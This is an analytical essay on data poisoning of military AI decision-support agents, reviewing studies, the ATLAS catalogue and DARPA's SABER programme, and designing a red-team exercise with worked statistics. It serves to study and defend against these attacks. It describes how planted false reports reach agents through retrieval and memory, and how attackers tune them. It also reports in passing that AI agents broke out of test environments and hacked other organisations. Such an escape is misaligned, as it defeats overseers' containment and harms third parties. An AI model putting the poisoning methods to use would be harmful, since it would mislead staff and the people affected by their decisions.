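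After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images to implicate Ukrainian forces. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded in 2015 that the ministry had misdated and altered them. The images were meant for people, but an AI agent could find the same files in an image archive years later.

Public accounts of these incidents show that false data reached tracking displays, navigation receivers or news audiences, but not that an AI system drew a wrong conclusion from it. A tracking site can plot a false position without assessing whether the ship is there. In the 2021 case, a webcam was enough to show that the data was false, which suggests that an agent with access to an independent sensor could also have detected the falsification.

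### The public record of military cases

None of these audits or incidents, and none of the cases in Hershkovitz's primer, is a confirmed poisoning of a military decision-support agent. To confirm one, an investigator would need the false record, the agent's log showing that it retrieved or learned from that record, and a recommendation that changed as a result. Outsiders could find the false record, but the log and the recommendation would probably be classified.

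A military that discovered falsified data in its decision-support systems would have good reason to keep it secret, because an announcement would tell the attacker that the method had worked. The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred, and neither that absence nor the Pravda network's volume is evidence that one has. The network's 15 million articles show that an adversary can keep publishing for years, and the chatbot audits show that some civilian systems then retrieve and repeat false claims. It is not publicly known whether a military feed has collected such a claim or whether a staff has ever acted on one.

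## Military studies, war games and research on human operators

Civilian experiments show that false data can change an AI agent's answer, but the researchers choose the agent, the questions and the attacker's access. Military researchers can add a real drone, a planning method that officers already use, or an enemy with a known doctrine. Their studies are most useful for showing which attacks would fail in the field. The most detailed of these studies tested altered inputs instead of poisoned data. Only two tested poisoning, and they used simple classifiers, not decision-support agents.

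### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

By 2022 researchers had published thousands of papers on fooling AI, but many did not consider whether an army could use the methods. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined that question in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. In their scenario, the United States uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable asset that an enemy wants to hide. AI processes each stream of data, software combines the detections, and people review the results.

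The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues assumes an enemy working from outside the American network. They reason that an intruder who could alter the images could also do something more destructive, so they limit the enemy to physical changes, such as paint, stickers and reflectors. The study therefore covers evasion rather than poisoning.

In computer tests, a small image classifier was right 73% of the time without an attack. An attacker who knew everything about it could cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still cut it to 18%. One defence, scrambling the pixels in a way the attacker could not copy, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20% even without an attack.

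Patterns meant to confuse object detectors cut detection to nearly zero in all three models tested when applied digitally. The researchers then put printed patterns on a Jeep, drove it around a remote property and filmed it from a drone. The patterns interfered with detection only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve them. Surveillance aircraft fly much higher, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need patterns at least as big as football fields.

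They add that even a near-perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that fools the detector in 99% of frames leaves an average gap between correct detections of

$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

which is short enough to track the vehicle. (This treats each frame as a separate try. Consecutive frames look nearly the same, so the detector's errors would probably come in runs and the gaps could be longer.)

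The team simulated an attack on radar using corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing reflectors on vehicles lowered the model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57% to 32%. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56%. The bright spots would also attract a human analyst's attention. An enemy with the right transmitter might hide a vehicle from both the software and the analyst, and would then have no reason to use a trick that fools only the software. The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are less of a risk than academic papers imply, and that there are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide things.

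### How far this applies to false reports

The RAND study is not evidence that retrieval poisoning is impractical. The obstacles in its Jeep experiment were mostly physical, whereas a false report that a port has closed does not blur with altitude, and a bot operator can post it without having to paint a physical object. RAND's argument that an attacker with network access could do something worse does not apply either, because someone who posts on a public website never enters the network.

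The paper's emphasis on simpler means does apply to data poisoning by bots. An adversary that wants to keep a ship out of a port might do better to damage the port's crane than to spread false reports that it is broken. The paper's main recommendation, to combine different kinds of sensor, also applies, because a bot operator who can fill the web with false reports still cannot alter a radar image.

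Zhang and colleagues left for later work the enemy option that is closest to poisoning. Instead of hiding, the enemy could use decoys to produce false detections until the reviewers ran out of time or had to ignore the AI. A flood of false reports of port closures would have much the same effect on the people who must check them.

Later writing has mostly concentrated on network security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study and judges that, for an attacker who already has access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Both conclusions seem sound for attacks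 that require access to the system, but publishing a false news page requires none. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) comes closer to this problem, saying that AI systems face different attacks from traditional software because data shapes their behaviour.

### Poisoning compared with altering the input

In his master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, US Marine Corps major Brian Strom (2021) compared the two methods directly. He starts from the premise that troops facing autonomous weapons will have to deceive them, because gunfire cannot frighten a machine into taking cover. In his scenario, a defender trains a vehicle classifier on pictures from the open web. The attacker can alter one of those pictures in advance or alter the vehicle's camouflage later. Strom wanted to know which method needs the smaller change.

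He tested this on simulated points on a plane. A simple classifier draws a straight line between two clusters of points, and the attacker wants one chosen point to end up on the wrong side. The attacker can either alter the input by moving that point across the line, or poison the classifier by moving a training point until the line shifts past the target. Over 10,000 trials, the change needed for poisoning was on average about 165 times larger than the change needed to the input.

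Dilution probably explains much of this gap. A classifier of this kind places its line partly by the average position of each cluster. If the attacker moves one of *n* training points by a distance *d*, the cluster's average moves by only

$$\Delta \bar{x} = \frac{d}{n}$$

With 100 points in the cluster, the attacker has to move one point 100 units to shift the average by one unit. If this dilution is the main reason for the ratio of 165, the ratio would grow with the training set, and 165 would be specific to Strom's simulation. Dilution barely weakened the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

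The poisoned classifiers were also only 77.5% as accurate as before, so a defender who tested one on clean data would have noticed the drop. Strom's attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier and its training data. An attacker who knew only the general pattern of the data was at a considerable disadvantage. The poisoning method did not work reliably against a second type of classifier.

This is some evidence in favour of changing the vehicle when a soldier is deciding how to hide it. It is weaker evidence about bots, because distance is a poor measure of how much effort a false report takes. For example, writing that a port has closed takes no more effort than writing that it is running slowly. Strom points out that ordinary camouflage makes far larger changes than the minimal ones researchers calculate, and he proposes testing whether it also fools machine vision.

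In *Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems* (2023), Kamrani and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) tested poisoning on pictures of tanks. According to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, the researchers altered training images so that a classifier labelled some tanks as cars. The attacker needed only a rough idea of what type of system the defender used, which is a more realistic assumption than Strom's. ETN does not report the success rate, how many images the researchers altered or whether hiding the tank would have been easier, so the result is hard to compare with the Dutch test on military vehicles, in which the attackers had to poison 30% to 40% of the images to get even moderate results. The Swedish researchers saw few signs that anyone was using such attacks, but they expected a problem as armies adopted more AI.

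### Language models as judges of a military staff

For a 2025 CSIS report, Jensen and Strohmeyer had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini evaluate three designs for a headquarters staff built around AI agents. The models judged each design against three campaigns drawn from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a strike with massed firepower and an amphibious landing. The researchers ran the same prompts several times and compared the outputs. They also held three workshops with experienced officers. All three models preferred the Adaptive Staff, in which planning and operations agents keep revising the plan through feedback. According to the report, this design is also the most resilient to Chinese attempts to disrupt it.

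In their results, Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that Chinese forces could inject false intelligence into the Networked Staff, in which each staff section has its own agent, or manipulate its AI until decisions stalled. In the Relational Staff, an officer chooses between plans from competing groups of agents, and they warn that China could aim information operations at that officer. Few people would be trained for this job, so misleading one could matter a great deal. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend audit trails that record how agents reach their recommendations.

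An exercise like this can suggest what to test. If three models separately identify the same weak point, it should be examined, but their answers are not three independent findings if the models were trained on much of the same text.

The study cannot measure resistance to false data, because the models were judging written designs. A model's prediction that an Adaptive Staff would recover from planted intelligence would have to be tested by building one, giving it a false report and seeing whether the plan changes. The outputs also relied on much of what an attacker would try to undermine. In the blockade scenario, for example, they relied on AI to pick out patterns in Chinese ship and aircraft movements, which depends on the tracks being genuine.

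The winning design may have a weakness that the scoring did not measure. Its advantage comes from feedback between agents, but that feedback can also make a single false post about a port appear confirmed as agents repeat it to each other. A general description of a staff does not show whether its agents would keep track of their sources.

### Chinese intent at second hand

The CSIS exercise is also weak evidence about what China plans to do. As Jensen and Strohmeyer describe it, the stated aim of Chinese doctrine is to paralyse American decision-making with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, but this is an American summary. The claim that Chinese forces would poison the data of AI agents is an inference from that doctrine, made partly by language models that the researchers had asked to imagine an attack. An analyst would have to work from the Chinese military texts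 themselves to establish stated intent.

Showing that an actor can poison data requires a different kind of evidence, such as a recovered tool, a documented trial or a campaign that investigators traced to its operators. Hershkovitz writes that networks linked to the United Front Work Department, an arm of the Chinese Communist Party, hired freelancers to make subtle changes to Wikipedia. This shows that such an organisation can get slanted text into a source that AI systems use, but not that anyone meant to mislead a military agent or could do so. Similarly, Russia's Pravda network can clearly publish in bulk, but its purpose is disputed.

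### Trust in a system that has always been right

A false record can lead to a wrong decision when an officer accepts a recommendation based on it. A report from the Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. One such error is over-reliance, which means accepting automated advice that a person would have rejected after examining the evidence more closely.

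If officers in a study caught half of a system's accidental errors, they would probably catch fewer than half of the planted ones. Accidental errors can fall on any subject, including those the officer knows well, whereas an adversary would choose a subject the officer knows little about and plant several reports that agree with one another. The Israeli insiders' claim that reviewers served as a rubber stamp for Lavender is testimony about over-reliance, but it does not involve an enemy who had falsified the data.

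Pfaff examines why officers trust a system. Their reasons include its past performance and its agreement with their own experience. He argues that relying on past performance can worsen the shortcomings of human judgement, while relying on experience can reinforce biases. An adversary can also easily exploit both, by planting what an officer already expects to see or by waiting until the system has built a good record before interfering.

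Suppose an agent's first 200 recommendations all prove sound. A standard rule of thumb lets the staff be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

$$\frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

This holds only if the next recommendations are made under the same conditions as the first 200. An adversary can change those conditions by waiting until a crisis to post false information, and nobody could predict the change from the agent's clean record.

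Pfaff instead proposes three measures for assessing how well the people, tools and data as a whole fit their environment. He designed them for AI-supported command in general, not for poisoning. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the port example.

| Measure | What Pfaff wants to know | How planted reports could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Does the system make the battlefield easier to understand? | The picture is clear, but the port in it is closed when the real one is open |
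| Inferential fit | Does it help people form plausible explanations? | Several false reports make the wrong explanation look the most plausible |
| Adaptive fit | Do decisions improve over time through feedback? | The staff never learns that the decision was wrong |

In his opening example, which shows the approach at its best, sensors detect armoured vehicles spread out in an odd pattern. The soldiers suspect a feint, or a force protecting something valuable such as air defences, and have the system look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea. The system revises its estimate as evidence arrives. This is much better than accepting a classifier's label, but an enemy who could guess what the soldiers will look for could fake those signs. The soldiers would be safer if they also looked for signs that would rule their ideas out.

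Adaptive fit looks like the most useful of the three against poisoning, since contact with the real world eventually exposes false information. But a wrong recommendation can prevent that contact. If the agent diverts a ship because of a false report that a port's crane is broken, the crew won't find out that the crane works, and the staff may record the diversion as a success.

Better explanations from the system would be of limited help. Shaza Arif (2025), writing in The Forge, an Australian defence department publication, notes that explainable AI can help people find spurious correlations but does not make a model more robust. In retrieval poisoning, an accurate explanation would cite the false report as the reason for the recommendation, so the officer would at least know which report to check.

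Jensen and Strohmeyer expect that officers who do not understand how an agent reaches its conclusions will trust it blindly or dismiss it altogether. An adversary can gain from either reaction. Hershkovitz lists managing analysts' confidence in a degraded system as an open research problem.

### Human checking against speed

The usual remedy for over-reliance is to have a person check the agent's work. Arif calls this one of the main and most effective ways to reduce the threat, but adds that a decision-support system is an advantage only if commanders can use its speed, which checking may take away. Jensen and Strohmeyer make a stronger case for speed. They expect the United States to fight an opponent with advantages in time, space and forces, so a smaller staff must make up for the lack of numbers by producing options faster. They concede that expert reviewers could slow the Networked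 Staff and that an officer choosing between plans could slow a strike.

FOI built a language model for planning under time pressure and tested it in two studies with 71 participants in total, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The studies found that language models can support tactical planning but still have several limitations. These findings do not show how often an officer with little time to check the model's output would miss a planted error.

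Pfaff argues that the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, rather than from deciding fastest, and that adapting requires people who can notice when something is wrong. He also cites a 2024 Georgetown University report that a fire support team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had required significantly more in the Iraq War. The army could use some of the staff time saved for checks if it does not use all of it to cut staff.

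US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. If an independent check of each target took 20 minutes (an invented figure), the checks would take 114 hours of work a day, or about ten people on 12-hour shifts. Adding those people could maintain the number of strikes per day, but each strike would still be delayed by 20 minutes, and a target might move in that time.

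Whether a check is worth its delay depends on what it can find. A simple rule is to check when

$$p \times c \times L > D$$

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation rests on false data, *c* the chance that the check reveals this, *L* the cost of acting on the error and *D* the cost of waiting. Suppose an unnecessary diversion costs a ship five days and a check takes half a day. If a call to the harbour master would expose a false closure 80% of the time, the call is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 12.5%. If the officer only searches the web and finds the same bot pages, *c* might be 5%. Then *p* would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, so the search is never worth half a day. In a strike, *L* includes civilian deaths, which nobody can sensibly convert into days, and a check is justified at a much lower level of suspicion.

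A check that comes too late for one decision can still expose the campaign behind the attack, a benefit that the argument about speed tends to leave out. In the Second World War, each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what mattered was how quickly a side noticed the failure, withdrew the device and issued a new one. For AI under attack, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours. Detection time varies widely and depends partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

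Say the staff examines a random 5% of 342 daily recommendations, and false data has corrupted 2% of them. If every check is good enough to reveal the corruption, the staff finds the first case after an average of

$$\frac{1}{342 \times 0.05 \times 0.02} \approx 2.9 \text{ days}$$

By then the agent would have made about 20 corrupted recommendations. A logistics staff might accept that if the result was a few late ships, but for a targeting staff it could mean 20 wrong strikes. This is a strong reason to check every strike recommendation that can wait and to use spot checks mainly for supply.

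## Red-teaming against poisoned data

A red team can look for an agent's vulnerability to poisoned data before anyone relies on the agent, whereas spot checks find poisoning only after it has started to give bad advice. Militaries already red-team their networks, and AI companies red-team their models, but an agent can pass both kinds of test and still advise a ship to avoid an open port because of a false news report.

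### Why the usual tests can pass

A network penetration test checks whether a team can break into a network, so it doesn't cover bots that only publish false reports. Harmful-content tests, in which a team tries to get a model to write something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, also miss these reports. A sentence like "The port is closed" isn't forbidden content, whether or not it is true, so the model has no reason to refuse to write it.

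| Test | What the team tries to do | What counts as a failure | What it shows about a false port report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network penetration | Break into the system | The team gets in | Nothing, since the agent fetches the report itself |
| Harmful content | Get the model to write something forbidden | The model complies | Nothing, since the report is harmless text |
| Prompt injection | Hide commands in what the agent reads | The agent obeys | Little, since the report contains no command |
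| Data poisoning | Plant false facts where the agent will find them | The staff accept a wrong recommendation | How often the report changes a decision |

Skill at hacking does not protect an agent from poisoned data. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a practice network for attackers, so the result shows how well these models break into systems, not whether they can detect false information. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* were built to exploit software flaws, and they accepted false write-ups when they had nothing to check them against.

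Older cybersecurity tests are still worth running. A penetration test, for example, may reveal how a thief could copy the agent's list of sources, the information a bot operator most needs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a Pentagon-funded paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, calls AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming" in its title (2025). That seems right for the rules of a test, such as who authorises it and who sees the findings. Testing for poisoning differs mainly in what counts as a successful attack.

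### Calls for a different kind of test

Proposals for a military AI red team are about five years old. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major Rena DeHenre of the US Air Force proposed a central team to look for weaknesses in AI across the Defense Department. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, who oversaw Air Force intelligence and cyber policy, drew attention to the idea at a conference, where she asked what the service was doing to defend its algorithms and training data once it had them. The magazine also quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which found that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated the protection of AI as "an afterthought".

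A central red team makes sense because few people have the skills. But it would know less than a local team about any one command's data, and poisoning depends heavily on which feeds an agent reads.

In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, analyst Mark Ginsberg argues that current exercises check whether a model produces harmful content when prompted, but not whether adversarial training data has already shaped it. He wants testers to look for that influence. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of events in the South China Sea and get one that an influence operation has slanted.

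Ginsberg does not explain how to run such a test. Testers could ask the model several hundred factual questions in English, Russian and Chinese, and compare its answers with facts they have checked. Wrong answers that consistently favour one government would be a warning, but they would not show that anyone had poisoned the model. Ginsberg points out that Israeli, Gulf and American limits on reporting also affect what models learn.

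This test would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger. Ginsberg also says that only full retraining can fix a model that has absorbed such content. That is too pessimistic, because further training removed some of the backdoors in Souly's experiments.

Hershkovitz wants red teams and war games to test how analysts and decision-makers behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. The aim is to "stress test institutions, not just models", and to follow false information through a real decision. Hershkovitz also advises commands to assume that some poisoning will occur and to write procedures for working under that uncertainty. This approach is the most useful of the proposals for decision support because the damage depends on whether staff accept the AI's recommendation. Ginsberg's test is still necessary because staff can't compensate for a slant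 that nobody has measured.

### How MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks

To compare what they have tried, red teams need a common list of attacks. The best-known list for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that traditional cybersecurity models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

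The July 2026 edition from MITRE (2026) has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as reconnaissance or getting access. Each tactic includes techniques, which are methods for reaching that goal. Each technique has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

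| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out which sources an agent searches | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Demonstrated |
| Writes a false report that a search is likely to return | Retrieval Content Crafting | Demonstrated |
| Gets the report into the collection that the agent searches | RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated |
| Falsifies a database that one of the agent's tools reads | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible |
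| Corrupts the data that a developer trains on | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |

These ratings describe the evidence for each type of attack and don't measure how dangerous it is or how often it succeeds. Training-data poisoning is rated "realized" because it has happened to at least one AI system, but that does not make it more likely than retrieval poisoning to change a recommendation about a port.

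Some of the bots' methods don't fit the catalogue well. The entry for tool data covers sources that the victim owns, trusts or has connected, and suggests that a page on the attacker's own website may belong under "Drive-by Compromise". But the "Drive-by Compromise" entry describes pages containing hidden commands or malicious code. A bot's news page with one false fact and no command fits neither entry very well, although it would count as RAG poisoning once the agent's search system had indexed it. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who get a model to save instructions or preferences in its memory, which is closer to prompt injection than to a false note about a crane.

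Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE updates ATLAS monthly and that their project with industry has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project also began writing playbooks, which are ready-made scripts for imitating an attack. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, but a team that wants to test for false facts would probably have to write its own playbook.

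### SABER and its results so far

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the SABER programme to build a model red team for battlefield AI. The programme's web page, *SABER*, says nobody had shown that the attacks in academic papers work in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers had complete control over the data in most earlier demonstrations, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

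In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, says testers had been "overly focused on the model". He lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight such points on a diagram. At three of them, an attacker can poison the data or the model by arranging the scene where sensors collect training data, entering the database, or changing the model directly.

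The programme has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and the other with a drone. In the vehicle exercise, one team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed over rough ground and the red team tries to lower it. Each exercise has four experiments, beginning with a baseline. Bastian scores the red team with the formula

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

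where *B* is the system's performance without an attack and *N* its performance under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. A higher *R* means that the red team does more damage, or does it faster or at lower cost. The required improvement is 20% over the baseline by the third experiment.

Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 miles an hour to 8, so that *P* is 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 2.14. If the red team then cuts its time and cost to 0.38 each, *R* rises by 21%, although the vehicle is no slower than before. That is a reasonable way to judge a red team, but a commander who wants to know how safe a system is should look at *P* by itself. (The slides call 1/*R* a proxy for operational risk, which seems backwards, since 1/*R* falls when attacks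 do more damage or cost less.)

A larger limitation for decision support is that SABER does not cover language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the exercises concentrate on "discriminative AI", meaning models that classify or detect things. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models. But industry mostly lacks access to military feeds and staffs, so neither SABER nor industry is well placed to test an agent that uses a language model to read military data.

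SABER's methods could help fill that gap. According to DARPA, the exercises will test poisoned data pipelines and vary how much the red team knows about the system and how stealthy its attacks are. They will also measure the effect on a human supervisor's decisions. But DARPA would not guarantee that the team running the system will retrain it on the red team's poisoned data.

No exercise results are public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract in February. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. It is leading work on physical attacks, so some of the first findings may be about evasion. If the 24-month schedule began with the February contracts,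 the ground-vehicle exercise should run until early 2027.

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot programme through which the US Army is buying agents that read its network sensors and respond to intruders. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defence, warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". The Army wants a complete audit trail of the agents' actions, a kill switch and an undo function. The audit trail would be very useful in a poisoning test if it also recorded what the agent had read. The undo function would reverse a command, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network, but it probably would not remove a false note from an agent's memory.

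Fifteen technology companies went to the Pentagon this year to work through a scenario in which an adversary launches thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. The scenario tests how quickly, and at what volume, defenders can respond to intruders. An agent could do well in it while still relying on false data.

### An exercise for a decision-support agent

A test that combined Hershkovitz's proposal with SABER's access levels might begin by listing everything the agent reads. For each source, the red team would record who outside the military can write to it, how long a new item takes to reach the agent, and whether another source could contradict it. This step could take weeks for a system like Maven, which has well over a hundred sources. It may be the most valuable part of the test, because a command can remove an unnecessary anonymous feed without running any trials.

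The red team has to decide how much access the attacker has before it writes any false records. DARPA's levels are white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box, which run roughly from full knowledge of the system to none. Bots on the open web are closest to hidden-box, while an insider might be white-box. If the team chose the level afterwards, it could report an alarmingly high attack success rate that no outsider could achieve, or a reassuringly low one because its attacker knew too little.

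The trials need an isolated copy of the agent, with the same model, memory, search tools and stored documents but no connection to live systems. Otherwise the red team's false report could spread into real databases and mislead somebody months later. The isolation also has to stop the agent from breaking out. DefenseScoop reports that several leading AI companies disclosed this year that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

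The red team should list each false record in a separate register so that it can trace and delete the record afterwards. An agent or an officer might notice a tag in the record itself. The agent's summaries and saved notes won't match the record's original text, so the team would also have to follow the record through the agent's logs.

The team then runs matched trials, giving the agent each question once with the false record and once without it, and keeping everything else the same. It should repeat each pair, because agents give different answers on different runs. It should also include some trials in which a surprising report is true. Without these, an agent that dismissed every report of a closed port would get a perfect score for resisting poisoning, even though it would send ships to ports that were actually closed.

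Officers should handle the recommendations under their usual time limits. They would have to agree beforehand to an exercise that includes deception, but they should not know which trials contain it. No officer should see both the clean and poisoned versions of a question, since their memory of the first would influence their second answer.

Finally, the team measures detection and recovery by recording how long the staff take to notice a problem, whether they find the record that caused it, and whether they remove the notes and summaries that repeat it. The team then asks the agent the same questions as before. If the agent still advises against the port after the staff have deleted the report, the staff have missed a copy.

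### A worked example

Say the red team runs 200 poisoned trials, each about a port that is open but that a planted report describes as closed. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

| Stage | Trials | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| The team plants a false record | 200 | |
| The agent retrieves it | 160 | 80% |
| The recommendation adopts it | 72 | 45% |
| The staff fail to catch the error | 24 | 33% |

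The staff catch 48 of the 72 wrong recommendations and miss 24, so the attack gets all the way through in

$$\frac{160}{200} \times \frac{72}{160} \times \frac{24}{72} = \frac{24}{200} = 12\%$$

of the trials. Suppose also that these 24 are the only errors that get past the staff. In 200 matched clean trials, the staff still accept a wrong recommendation 8 times, or 4%, because agents and officers make mistakes without any help from an enemy. The poisoning therefore adds 8 percentage points of risk. A team that reported only the 12% would be blaming the attacker for a third of the errors that would probably have happened anyway.

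The same exercise could produce several attack success rates, depending on how success is defined. The rate is 80% if the system only has to retrieve a false record, 36% if it has to make a wrong recommendation, and 12% if the staff also have to miss the error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can serve as measurements of a system's safety. To produce comparable rates, two contractors would need at least to define success the same way, give the attacker the same access, use similar false records and allow the same number of tries.

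Chance also matters. If all the trials were independent, the added risk of 8 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 13. But the team may well have used 20 port scenarios ten times each, and repeats of one scenario tend to come out alike. With the discount for shared errors that Bara gives for reports, and ρ at 0.5, ten repeats are worth

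$$\frac{10}{1 + 0.5 \times 9} \approx 1.8$$

independent trials, and all 200 are worth about 36. The margin then grows to about 12 points, and the test can't rule out that the poisoning had no effect. More scenarios would help much more than more repeats.

The command can also use the rates at each stage to choose a remedy. Here the agent retrieves the false record most of the time, so the command might start with the feed that supplied it. Halving the retrieval rate would halve the final rate to 6%, as long as the later shares stayed the same. Halving the share of errors that the staff miss would also bring the final rate to 6%, but the staff would have to catch 60 of the 72 errors instead of 48, and those checks take time.

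### A test with no failures

If a red team runs 100 trials and nothing gets through, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is

$$0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%$$

so a clean result would be unusual but not remarkable. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 trials without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. All of these figures apply only to the attacks that the team tried.

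A real attacker can do better than the test did by adapting. Suppose the red team in the worked example wrote 20 different false records and tried each ten times. Its 24 successes could be spread evenly, or 18 of the records could have succeeded 5% of the time and the other two 75% of the time:

$$180 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.75 = 9 + 15 = 24$$

The average is 12% either way, but an attacker who could find the two effective records would use only those and succeed in three out of four tries. An attacker could look for them by testing the attack on an offline copy of the target, which MITRE lists as "Verify Attack". A bot operator can't copy a classified system, but can often rent a similar commercial model to practise on.

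A team should report the attack success rate for its most effective planted record as well as the average. It should also retest that record in fresh trials, because the best result out of 20 will be partly due to luck. After the defenders have made their fixes, the attackers should get another round. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, tuning the planted text roughly doubled its effect on one memory system, so a test using only the untuned text would have measured about half of what the attack could do.

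### People, software or bots as the attacker

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes manual red-teaming as still critical for finding new kinds of attack. For example, a logistics officer might know that the agent's feed includes a local harbour pilots' newsletter, a source no general tool would identify. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one way to attract more people, a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks, which are tactics that get leading AI models to break their own rules. A similar contest for planting false facts could use an invented port with invented feeds, but not a classified system.

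Software can try many more variations. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent that builds attacks from more than 45 strategies and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt, then links the findings to ATLAS. According to its title, this cuts the work "from weeks to hours". The strategies it describes are mostly jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered inputs, so a team would still need to supply believable false facts.

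Automated tests often use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Small errors by this judge matter a lot when successes are rare. If an attack truly works 2% of the time and the judge is wrong in 5% of cases either way, the reported rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.8\%$$

and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Poisoning tests have an advantage here, because the team knows what it planted. When the agent has to choose between named ports, a simple program can check whether it picked the one that the false record was meant to favour.

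A red team would imitate the real threat most closely by setting bots against the agent. The bots would publish reports on a simulated web for weeks, see which pages a simulated search engine ranked highly, and rewrite the rest. They should not see the agent's recommendations, since a real bot operator usually wouldn't. This would test the effects of repetition and apparent agreement between sources, which a single planted record can't. However, after a thousand posts, the team may not be able to tell which one changed the agent's answer.

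A red team would do well to have people devise the attacks first, then use software to vary them, and use bots only for the few that work. The human staff should then see a selection of the results, because they can't review thousands of trials.

### Secrecy, realism and cost

Participants in SABER's exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish. These restrictions make sense because a published list of successful attacks would help an enemy. But secrecy also keeps the findings from allies and from civilian users of the same models, and it shrinks the pool of testers. DARPA says that foreign students and professors can join university teams only if they are US persons, a category that includes permanent residents, and that universities must keep non-citizens away from classified work. A fair compromise might be to publish the method and the overall rates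 but withhold the false records and the names of the feeds.

A test is less realistic because it needs more errors than staff would normally see. In the worked example, at least 72 of the 400 recommendations (18%) were wrong. An officer who keeps finding errors will start to check everything, but may check very little after seeing 200 sound recommendations in a row. The staff's catch rate of two-thirds is therefore probably higher than it would be in normal use. For those 72 errors to make up only 5% of what the staff saw, the team would have to show them 1,440 recommendations.

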